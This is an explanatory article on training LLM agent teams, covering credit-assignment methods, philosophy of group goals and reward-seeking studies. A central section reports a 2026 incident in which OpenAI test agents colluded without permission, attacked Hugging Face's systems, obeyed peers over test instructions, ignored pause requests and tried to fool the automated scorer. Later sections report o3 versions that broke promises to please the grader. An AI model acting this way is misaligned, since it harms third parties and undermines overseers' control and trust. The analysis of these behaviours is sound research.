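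Kimi's announcement of K2.5 gives a limit of 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of trained agent teams, reports that the next version, K2.6, raised these limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps and added a preview feature for coordinating with people and with other companies' agents. These figures describe how K2.6 operates, so they don't show whether Moonshot still froze the subagents in training.

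More parallel work does not always save more time. In *SwarmBench* (2026), K2.5 kept more subagents running at once than any other model, but its time saving was no greater than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, which ran slightly fewer. *SwarmBench* attributes time savings to how well the orchestrator organizes the work, for instance by avoiding repeated work and unnecessary waiting.

### Estimating what each message was worth

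Giving every member the same credit worked well in the number task, partly because the same simple behavior was useful for every member. Early in training, teams in which each member made one announcement succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than teams that relied on direct messages. Comparing whole teams was enough to reveal this advantage. Shared credit is less informative when members do different jobs, because a member that makes a good plan is penalized when another member later makes an arithmetic mistake.

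*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes C3, a method that assigns credit to a message by replacing it with several sampled alternatives. The rest of the team continues from each alternative to the end, possibly several times. Suppose one plan leads to a correct answer in three of four runs, while three alternative plans succeed in a quarter of their runs on average. The first plan gets a credit of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Like a difference reward, this compares the result with what would have happened otherwise, but the alternative outcomes come from actual runs instead of predictions.

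Chen and colleagues checked C3's rankings of alternative messages against rankings based on 16 runs per message. With four runs per message, C3's rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with the 16-run rankings, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data. They then used C3 to train a team of two agents, one that wrote a plan and one that wrote a solution. Averaged over five training runs, the team scored 8.3 points higher on MATH500 than a team trained with MAGRPO, which gives all agents the team's score.

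The method requires a record of everything that could affect the rest of the run. A program can restore a conversation from its text, but it may be unable to restore a website that has since changed. Larger teams also require more extra runs. If a program is limited to eight runs per problem and the team writes five messages, it cannot test even two alternatives for every message.

*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) avoids these extra evaluations. It is designed for agents that act in a fixed order. From a batch of attempts, it estimates how much each agent's action adds to the team's reward, assuming that the contributions simply add up. It then credits each agent with its own contribution plus its effect on the agents that act later. To estimate that effect, it has the model generate possible continuations but does not need to score them.

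In a simulation with 16 agents, the error in COSAC's credit was 30 times smaller than with a uniform team score. Deshmukh and colleagues also trained teams of language models and measured their regret, the reward they lost during training compared with the best possible result. On Python coding, COSAC's regret was 61 percent lower than with the uniform score. On science questions, it was 17 percent lower than with the best competing method that did not use a critic. Lower regret shows that a team earned more reward during training, but the team was not necessarily as far ahead once training ended.

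COSAC can do worse than a uniform team score when agents' contributions are not additive. Suppose one agent picks 0 or 1 at random, and a second agent sees this choice before making its own. The team earns 1 if the choices differ and 0 if they match. At first, the second agent also picks at random, so each of its actions earns 0.5 on average. The additive estimate therefore gives neither action any credit, and the second agent learns nothing. With a uniform team score, the program reinforces only the attempts in which the choices differed, so the second agent can learn to choose the opposite number. Deshmukh and colleagues solve games of this kind by adding terms for pairs of actions, but this requires deciding which combinations to include.

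## Observed behavior of agent groups in use

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents separately when they found one another and began to cooperate without permission. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to get information for the rest. *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (Morris, 2026) discussed these agents in Fortune on October 2. In November, i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) described the sacrifices as cases documented by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

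### What happened in July

The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote after six days at OpenAI. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day.

In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The agents were told that any other route would count as a failure, and they were not asked to help one another. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days, and meant to keep them apart. Some tasks were impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents later discussed were among those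 198.

On July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help in an internal service that all the agents could reach. Within three hours, 53 agents were posting there, and by July 13 the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), Hugging Face reported that an autonomous agent system had reached internal datasets and credentials and spread through several of the company's computer clusters over a weekend.

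METR found that most agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but believed the grader would read their records and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had. Before METR's finding, early commentators had thought the aim was theft, and Willison (2026) wrote in July that the model had broken out to steal the answers.

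### Agents that gave up their own runs

Agents called themselves "poisoned" once they had seen their flag by improper means, because they thought their score was void. Several of the group's projects needed an agent to risk its own run, for example by shutting down the software it was supposed to attack to see what would replace it. A coordinating agent, PHASEONE[big], assigned recruiters to find volunteers with little budget left. METR describes these cases, among others:

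| Agent | What it had to lose | Influence of other agents | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| EARLY[big] | A very large budget, though it thought its score was probably void | Others told it to sacrifice its run | Agreed; the result is unknown |
| KAM1196A | Its remaining budget, with a score it valued less after an early mistake | Another agent said the result would "save hundreds" and held it to a promise | Tried to delay, then apparently agreed |
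| An unnamed test subject | Its target software, with a score it thought void | A coordinator approved the test if it accepted "permadeath" | Decided to run the test |
| 53927 | A small remaining budget | Another agent urged it to volunteer | Accepted; its record ends right after the test |
| 49903 | Its own score | None recorded; it had proposed this type of experiment | Withdrew, judging the risk too high |

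METR does not give the total number of sacrifices. It interprets them as part of a general inclination to help "peers", and it noticed no agents trying to free-ride on the others' work. The investigation did not cover how this inclination arose in training.

Helping peers was also a much less common motive for the attack than getting information about the scorer or access to it. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 joined for information or access, and 21 to help peers or the group. The analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR warns that this model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose records it read.

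Most of the volunteers in the table thought they had little to lose. EARLY[big] reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Under Hamilton's rule, even a small regard for others is enough to favor helping when the cost *C* is close to zero. The volunteers were mistaken about the cost, since a flag they considered worthless would have earned a pass, but their choices reflect what they believed rather than how the grader actually worked. A volunteer that knew it had a good chance of passing would be much stronger evidence of self-sacrifice.

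### Weights, training and rewards

About 95 percent of the agents ran on one unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so most shared weights, but the group as a whole was not a clone.

The agents had also had some training in teamwork. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company trains its frontier models to delegate work to subagents and exchange information with them through an official tool. In rare cases, agents without that tool improvised their own channels during training, and training reinforced this behavior. OpenAI believes the behavior began as a generalization from training with the official tool. It has not disclosed whether the agents in that training shared a reward.

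In the July test, each agent had its own task and its own score. Testing does not change a model's weights, so the agents could not have learned to cooperate from the results. Their tendency to cooperate must have come from earlier training, the messages they read, or both.

Less is known about two other groups. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs at the UK AI Security Institute, partly by using accounts that other agents had created. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on a public wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and shared answers to web-search tasks. The site's investigators think this group was separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

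Anthropic has also deliberately grouped copies of Claude, as its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes. The copies often behaved alike. In one project, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their code branch. But similar behavior did not reliably produce teamwork. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all defected at the same time, even though they could communicate. When three copies had to rewrite the same program in three different languages, they sabotaged one another, though almost all groups of the newest model tested eventually agreed to a truce.

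Copies could also cooperate for private gain. Agents that were each told to maximize their own profit in a pricing game had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. But a common task did not guarantee that agents would pool what they knew. Groups of four had to choose between two options, with the decisive facts divided among their members. For most models, the groups chose correctly in 17 to 36 percent of cases, while a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

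| Group | Same weights? | Trained together? | Common reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents in July | About 95 percent ran on one model | Trained to work with subagents; details not public | Not in the test; not public for training |
| Mythos 5 at the UK institute | Yes, or nearly so | Unknown | Unknown |
| Agents on the wiki | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic's groups of copies | Yes, within each group | Unknown | Some had a common task, others had separate or conflicting goals |

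### Organization, swarm or tribe?

The July group had influential coordinators, but no single agent commanded it. PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work traceable to it. However, METR estimates that it sent only about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) nonetheless describes the group as an organization with a sprawling hierarchy and a boss.

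Morris argues that the group was a tribe, not a swarm. In a swarm, each member reacts to its neighbors, as ants do when they follow a scent. Members of a tribe copy shared norms, follow members with prestige, make sacrifices for the group and maintain institutions that outlast individuals. Some of the agents' behavior fits the description of a tribe well. They used commands such as HOLD and VETO, and one agent passed its notes to a successor with more budget. Another set up an inbox for replies, and others copied the practice.

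Two of Morris's other examples are weaker. Morris compares the agents' digital signatures to identity badges, but METR counted only 429 signed messages, and the practice began on the last day of the period it studied. Morris also sees the agents' efforts to alter their records as managing their reputation, but in every case METR saw, the aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

The agents are also hard to classify as a swarm or a tribe because they communicated by leaving marks in a shared place, much as ants do. Ants can divide work this way without a shared culture.

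Gizmodo's *How Groupthink, Altruism, and Peer Pressure Led OpenAI Models to Hack* calls the group a "hive mind" but also compares its members to people swept up in a mob. OpenAI describes a less unified group, in which some agents blocked others' work and ignored requests to pause, and a few refused to take part in the attack because they considered it unethical.

### Why would an agent give up its score?

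Simple reciprocity is a poor explanation, because METR found only a few explicit trades and an agent that ends its own run cannot collect a favor in return. Commentators have proposed several other explanations, and more than one may be true.

*Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* suggests that OpenAI trained groups of agents on the sum of their scores. Suppose each of five agents has a 20 percent chance of solving its task, worth one point, and one agent can give up its chance to raise the others' to 40 percent. With individual rewards, that agent would lose 0.2 points on average. But the group's expected total would rise from 1 to 1.6, so training on the summed score would reinforce the sacrifice. Robot clones evolved similar sacrifices when selection acted on whole teams.

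The agents would then have kept a habit that no longer benefited them, because the July test had no shared score. The post notes that some agents helped the group even after solving their own tasks. However, the teamwork that OpenAI has described involves subagents, and a subagent without a scored answer of its own sacrifices no score by helping. The hypothesis would therefore require training that OpenAI has not disclosed.

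**Obedience.** A comment on the same post proposes that agents trained to carry out other agents' instructions will do so even when it lowers their own score. This fits the reasoning of KAM1196A, which wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." In another case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorized code until a peer wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The sociologist Or Rubin similarly suggests in i24NEWS that training agents to be agreeable makes them give in to repeated pressure.

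But the agents were disobeying the test's own instructions at the time, so an explanation based on obedience must account for why they followed their peers' requests instead. Obedience also does not explain the first "trip-wires", scripts that would send the group information about the scorer after an agent had finished. Agents set these up before the recruiting began, even though a faulty one could make its agent fail. When 49903 withdrew, it was weighing the possible benefit against the risk, not following an order. It put the chance that its experiment would help at under 5 percent and the risk at perhaps over 20 percent.

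*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) found that agents asked one another for help much more often when their instructions said they had been trained to collaborate. The researchers see this as crude evidence that collaborative training could have this effect. Obedience would explain the result equally well, because an agent may treat the added sentence as a request to collaborate.

**Imitation of human teamwork.** Rubin also points out that models learn from many written examples of solidarity and self-sacrifice. Models from several companies do tend to help other agents. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents using a GPT model did favors that bypassed the intended workflow on 67 to 70 percent of tasks, and agents using Claude did so on about 29 percent. These favors did not necessarily require any sacrifice from the helper. Human writing also contains many examples of rivalry and betrayal,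 so imitation alone does not predict which behavior an agent will copy.

If an agent expects its copies to make the same choice it does, cooperating can be rational, because defecting would mean they all defect. *Liquid intelligence* describes this argument as a doubtful explanation of the incident. The argument works best when everyone faces the same choice, whereas a volunteer knows that it will bear the loss and others will benefit. Still, the agents might all follow a rule that any agent with a void score volunteers.

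Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma shows that similar agents can also defect together. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested five models and found that only two, neither from OpenAI, showed more regard for members of their own model family.

*Liquid intelligence* favors the idea that agents have only a weak boundary between themselves and others, so one agent's text easily becomes part of another's plan. *When models identify as a swarm* suggests that a shared identity as members of the swarm spread through the messages. Both ideas fit OpenAI's finding that agents adopted goals from one another, but neither explains why some agents refused.

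### What would separate the explanations

Researchers could replay an agent's recorded run from just before it agreed to sacrifice that run, changing one feature at a time. They would first need to vary whether the agent believes it can still pass, because if it expects to fail, its score is worthless and any of the explanations could account for giving it up.

| Explanation | Change that should affect the rate of sacrifice | Other useful data |
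|---|---|---|
| Learned team objective | How much the group as a whole would gain | The reward formula in OpenAI's multi-agent training, and tests of the model before and after that training |
| Obedience | Whether a peer gives an order or only information | How training rewarded subagents for following instructions |
| Imitation of human teamwork | Whether the messages use words such as "team" and "sacrifice" | Tests of the model before any reinforcement learning |
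| Copies reasoning alike | Whether the agent believes the others run on the same model | Comparisons of groups of copies with mixed groups |

Existing replications mostly concern earlier steps. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, 35 agents lacked a key they needed for their task. All of them read other agents' posts, and 11 posted requests for their key, but no agent was asked to give up a score.

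A faithful replay would also need the original research model, which OpenAI deactivated after the incident and closed to researchers. The remaining model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ran only about 5 percent of the agents.

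## Philosophical arguments over who holds the goal

Even when agents have learned a team objective, it may be unclear who has that objective. Suppose four warehouse robots have learned from a common reward and now deliver shelves reliably. An engineer watching them might say that the team wants to deliver as many shelves as possible. That goal could belong to the team, to each robot separately, or only to the engineer. Some philosophers would say that the right description is whichever one best predicts the robots' behavior.

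### Four answers

The case for saying that the team holds the goal is that one objective explains what the robots do together. Robot 1 waits at the end of an aisle while robot 4 takes a longer route, and both moves make sense only when we consider the total number of deliveries. Theorists can also describe some groups as maximizing agents, or model a team as a single coordinator, but neither description shows that anything in the team represents the goal.

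The goal could instead belong to each member. All the passengers on a delayed train want it to arrive, but that doesn't make them a group that wants this. Four robots could each pursue a high team total in the same way. This explanation requires no agent besides the robots, and it would account for why a robot keeps working toward the total with unfamiliar partners. A group can also appear to have a goal that its members lack. In the simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues, treating countries as agents predicted their policies well even though their citizens wanted different things.

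A skeptic would say that only the designer has a goal, just as only the person who installed a thermostat wants the room warm. The robots have dispositions, such as turning left at a blocked aisle, which training strengthened because high reward followed them. Once training ends, the weights and the current observation are enough to explain every move.

The fourth answer comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarizes his view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. On this view, if "the team wants deliveries" predicts behavior better than the alternatives, the team has that goal, and there is no further fact to discover. This makes the question measurable, but doesn't settle it when two descriptions predict equally well.

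Biologists also have to choose whether to treat the individual or the group as the holder of the goal. Gardner (2019) writes that an explanation based on optimality has to specify who the agent is and what its goal is, and that evolutionary theory can guide the decision. Gardner adds that the choice between individual and group matters to the extent that their interests differ. Under a common reward their interests do not differ, but a very simple game shows that the choice can still matter.

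### The Hi-Lo game

In Hi-Lo, two players choose at the same time, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Player 2 chooses High | Player 2 chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses High** | 2 | 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Low** | 0 | 1 |

*Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) reports that nearly everyone chooses High, even when experimenters give the options neutral labels. Yet standard game theory cannot show that rational players should. Under that theory, each player should choose the best reply to what the other will probably do. If player 2 chooses High with probability *p*, player 1 expects 2*p* from High and 1 − *p* from Low, so High is better only if *p* is above 1/3. Player 1 cannot work out whether it is just from knowing that player 2 is rational, because player 2's best choice depends on what player 1 will do. If each expects the other to choose Low, both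 do best by choosing Low.

Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach separately developed a theory of "team reasoning" to explain why High is the rational choice. A player who reasons this way asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" Gold and Sugden set out the steps as an argument with four premises:

- I am a member of this group.
- It is common knowledge among us that each member identifies with the group, meaning that each thinks of it as a single unit that acts.
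- It is common knowledge that each member wants the group's payoff to be as high as possible.
- It is common knowledge that one combination of actions gives the highest payoff.

I should therefore do my part in that combination. The players rule out Low because they now compare whole combinations, and two Lows earn less than two Highs.

Gold and Sugden argue that changing what players want is not enough to get this result. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma receive 8 each if both cooperate and 6 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 10 and the other nothing. Now suppose each player cares only about the pair's average payoff, which is 8 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect and 5 if they choose differently. The game becomes a version of Hi-Lo. Defecting is no longer always better, but a player who expects the other to defect should still defect, because cooperating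 alone would lower the average from 6 to 5.

A common team reward replaces the members' individual payoffs, but each member may still choose its own action in response to the others. Gold and Sugden use the term "transformation of agency" for the further step in which the group becomes the unit that chooses.

*Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning* argues that team reasoning is one type of payoff transformation, though many other transformations lead to actions that team reasoning rules out. If so, the gap between a goal of the team and a goal of its members is narrower than Gold and Sugden suggest.

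Sugden and Bacharach also developed the theory in different directions. Bacharach thought people do not choose whether to identify with a group. Thinking in terms of "we" happens involuntarily, much as people see an ambiguous drawing as a duck or a rabbit. A team reasoner therefore has to allow for partners who do not think this way. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma above has a probability ω of thinking in terms of "we" and otherwise defects. If players cooperate whenever they think in these terms, their expected average payoff is 4ω² − 2ω + 6, which is better than the 6 from always defecting only if ω is greater than 1/2.

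Sugden's later version, in *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit* (2014), drops the idea that the members maximize one common utility function. Instead, members aim at common interests and can coordinate by following existing practices. This version might suit agents that keep to a convention from training even if a better one was possible, but only if they follow it for the sake of their mutual benefit.

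### Does a trained team need to reason?

Training can lead two agents to the same choice as team reasoning without either one considering what "we" should do. Suppose two robots with separate networks play Hi-Lo and begin by choosing at random. Each robot's partner chooses High half the time, which is more than the 1/3 above which High has the higher expected reward, so each update makes both robots more likely to choose High. If both began by choosing High only a fifth of the time, the same program would lead them to Low.

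For a task that never changes, an engineer needs only the result. But successful coordination does not show whether the team acts as a unit. In *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, Gold and Sugden (2006) raise the related objection that the main philosophical accounts of collective intention, at their core, imply that players have a collective intention in every Nash equilibrium, even one without cooperation. By that standard, two robots that always choose Low would have a collective intention, just as two that always choose High would.

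Reasoning makes a difference in situations that the agents have not practiced. To test for team reasoning, a researcher could give language-model agents an unfamiliar payoff table and let them play only once. Another Hi-Lo game would be a weak test, because a player who expects a random partner also chooses High. The climbing game is better, because a team reasoner would choose A, which gives the best result when both players choose it but does badly against a random partner.

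An agent that looked for the largest number in the table would also choose A. The researcher could therefore add games in which members' payoffs differ and the largest individual payoff belongs to an outcome that is bad for the team. The agents' statements about "we" would be useful supporting evidence, but a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that led to its action.

### Conditions for being an agent

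Other philosophers set out what any agent must have, then ask whether a group can have it. Christian List and Philip Pettit give three conditions, which *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarizes. An agent must have states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and the capacity to process both and act on them. List and Pettit argue that companies, governments and universities can meet all three. Pettit (2023) distinguished five elements of group agency. The first is flexibility in pursuing a purpose, and others concern the members' acquiescence, a voice that speaks for the group, and the capacity to make commitments.

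In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), the philosopher Samir Okasha asks whether statements about organisms' goals describe objective facts, reflect a human bias or serve as a useful heuristic. Okasha's condition for treating something as an agent is unity of purpose, meaning that its traits and activities all serve one overall goal. An eagle's eyes, wings and lungs do different jobs, but all help it survive and reproduce. If its wings served one end and its eyes another, biologists could still say what each part was for, but they could no longer describe the eagle as pursuing a goal.

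The table applies both tests to three kinds of trained team.

| Team | List and Pettit's conditions | Okasha's unity of purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights, common reward | Each member represents its own surroundings, but nothing combines these views unless the members communicate | Training favored behavior that raised one total, though some useless or harmful habits may remain |
| Separate weights, common reward | The same | The same, but each network can have its own bad habits |
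| Trained orchestrator, frozen helpers | The orchestrator combines the helpers' reports, makes a plan and acts on it | The helpers serve the purpose only as far as they follow instructions, because this team's reward never changed them |

Sharing weights makes little difference to either test. List and Pettit's conditions depend on how a group handles information and motives, and identical networks can handle these separately. Communication matters more. In Jha and colleagues' number task, once its teammates had announced their numbers, every agent could have all four in its context and act on them. Warehouse robots that don't communicate never combine their observations. A defender of the team could reply that a group's beliefs may be spread across its members, as a memory is spread across brain cells. That reply is more convincing when the parts constantly affect one another.

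The orchestrator's team comes closest to List and Pettit's conditions, and it can also answer the user through the orchestrator. However, it meets the conditions mainly because the orchestrator does. Similarly, when a shop owner with beliefs, goals and a plan hires contractors, we would normally attribute the plan to the owner. An engineer could test whose goal the team is pursuing by replacing its members. If the team pursues the same result with new helpers but a different one with a new orchestrator, the goal most likely belongs to the orchestrator.

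A common reward also doesn't guarantee that a team meets Okasha's condition. It gives all the members' training one purpose, but the condition applies to what the members actually do. A robot that holds on to shelves its teammates could deliver sooner weakens the team's unity of purpose, even though they all had the same reward.

### Looking for agents by changing the world

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) treat a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions began to have different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. The rock is therefore not an agent under their definition, although "it wants to stop the water" describes its effect well.

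Their main example is a mouse on ice, with cheese on its right 90 percent of the time and on its left otherwise. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses 75 percent of the time and slips the other way the rest of the time. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. An experimenter then changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75 percent of the time. If the mouse starts choosing left after it has had time to learn, its choice depended on where it would end up.

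A further experiment separates goals from means by making the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of its position. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. If it stops responding to changes in the cheese when its choice no longer has any effect, that confirms it was choosing for the sake of the cheese.

An engineer could run the same tests on the warehouse by swapping the effects of the "left" and "right" commands. Robots with fixed policies would drive into the shelves, so they would not count as agents. If the engineer resumed training, the robots' policies would adapt. By this definition, the training process is an agent but the policy it produces generally is not.

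Kenton and colleagues add that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. This partly supports the skeptic, although that process includes a training program as well as a designer. An orchestrator may be different. If it reads that one helper has stopped working and reassigns that helper's tasks, it is adapting without retraining.

According to *Concepts of agency in biology (Okasha 2023)*, a summary of one of Okasha's papers, biologists who treat organisms, genes or groups as if they were agents do not typically mean to treat evolution itself as an agent. They also leave open whether the organisms really have the attributes of agency.

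Kenton and colleagues' method has a serious limitation for teams, because their algorithm assigns all decisions that serve the same utility to one agent. In their example of a person and a robot assistant with a shared utility, the algorithm merges the two, which Kenton and colleagues call incorrect. It would do the same to any team with a common reward, so this result would not be evidence that the goal belongs to the team. They suggest that a future version might separate such agents by what each can remember.

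Who holds the goal also depends on how much detail a researcher includes in the model. In another of their examples, an actor follows a critic's advice and the critic tries to predict the reward. A detailed model of this system contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model contains only one agent.

### Measuring goal-directedness in a team and its members

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a number, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For every level of success at a proposed goal, they find the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. They then check how well the best of these policies predicts the system's actual choices:

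MEG = max E[Σ (log π(*d* | *x*) − log(1/*k*))]

Here *d* is a decision, *x* is the information available for it, and *k* is the number of options. The sum runs over all decisions, E is the average over the system's behavior, and the maximum is over the policies π just described. Subtracting log(1/*k*) compares the prediction with a random guess.

Suppose a mouse that can see its cheese moves toward it 80 percent of the time. The best matching policy also does so 80 percent of the time, and the logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual moves averages −0.50. A random guess averages −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score zero.

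The definition allows any set of decisions, so researchers can apply it to a whole team or to one member. Hi-Lo shows how the two can differ. In the last column, the partner's choice is part of the environment.

| What the pair always does | Both players' decisions together | One player's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose High | 1.39 out of 1.39 | 0.69 out of 0.69 |
| Both choose Low | About 0.3 out of 1.39 | 0.69 out of 0.69 |

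Each player in the second row pursues the common payoff as well as it can, since Low is the best reply to Low. But we would not expect a single agent with that goal to behave as the pair does. The most random way for two independent players to average the pair's payoff of 1 is for each to choose High two-thirds of the time, whereas these players always choose Low. For a team stuck at Low, the evidence therefore favors a goal that each member holds separately. When a team always chooses High, both descriptions predict its behavior perfectly, so Dennett's test does not distinguish them. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change the conditions, for example by giving the members new partners or removing one of them.

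When a team has an orchestrator, it is useful to compare how each agent's decisions score against different goals. A helper's decisions might score highly for finishing its own subtask but poorly for the quality of the team's final answer, while the orchestrator's decisions show the reverse. That would suggest the helper's goal is narrower than the team's.

A team's raw score cannot be compared directly with a member's, because the maximum possible score rises with the number of decisions. Scores also depend on the goal being tested, and any policy that never varies gets the highest score for the "goal" of producing its own actions. Easy goals provide little evidence of goal-directedness. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that an agent had to reach, its score for that goal fell although its policy was still optimal. They also warn that a score applies only to the conditions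 in which it was measured, so an apparent goal may stop predicting behavior elsewhere.

### Does a reward become a goal?

Even if a team or its members have a goal, it may not be the reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Such a robot would stop delivering shelves if it found a software fault that added points without deliveries. Most of what a robot learns does not require this preference. Training strengthens whatever computation came before high reward, and that computation may represent shelves and aisles but not the reward.

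Turner later limited the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which include PPO, the method behind MAPPO. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern disagrees and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The case is easiest to make for programs that predict the reward of several plans and carry out the best one.

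Turner's argument weakens any inference that a team trained on a common reward has a common goal, whether the goal belongs to the team or to its members. It supports the skeptic only partly, because it does not show that trained agents have no goals. Newer evidence also suggests that some models do learn to track what the training process rewards.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader (the program that scores its answers) rewarded a certain programming style while users or developers preferred the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. If the first copy used the style in 80 percent of its answers and the second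 in 30 percent, the gap in the grader's favor would be 50 percentage points.

This gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes a similar change in honesty when the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for its task.

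| Version of the model | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behavior depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted, which is hard to explain by fixed habits alone. But Højmark and colleagues measured something broader than Turner's reward optimizer. They count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases the grader only as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. They also treat reward-seeking as a tendency that can vary with the situation. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are about as plausible or more so.

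These experiments tested single models, not teams. If every member of a language-model team learned to seek the grader's approval, they would share a goal, but it would be approval rather than the team's result. Researchers could test this by giving two copies of a team opposite beliefs. One copy would learn that the grader rewards the team's result while users want each agent to finish its own part, and the other would learn the reverse. Members that cared about the team's result for its own sake would work for it in both cases.
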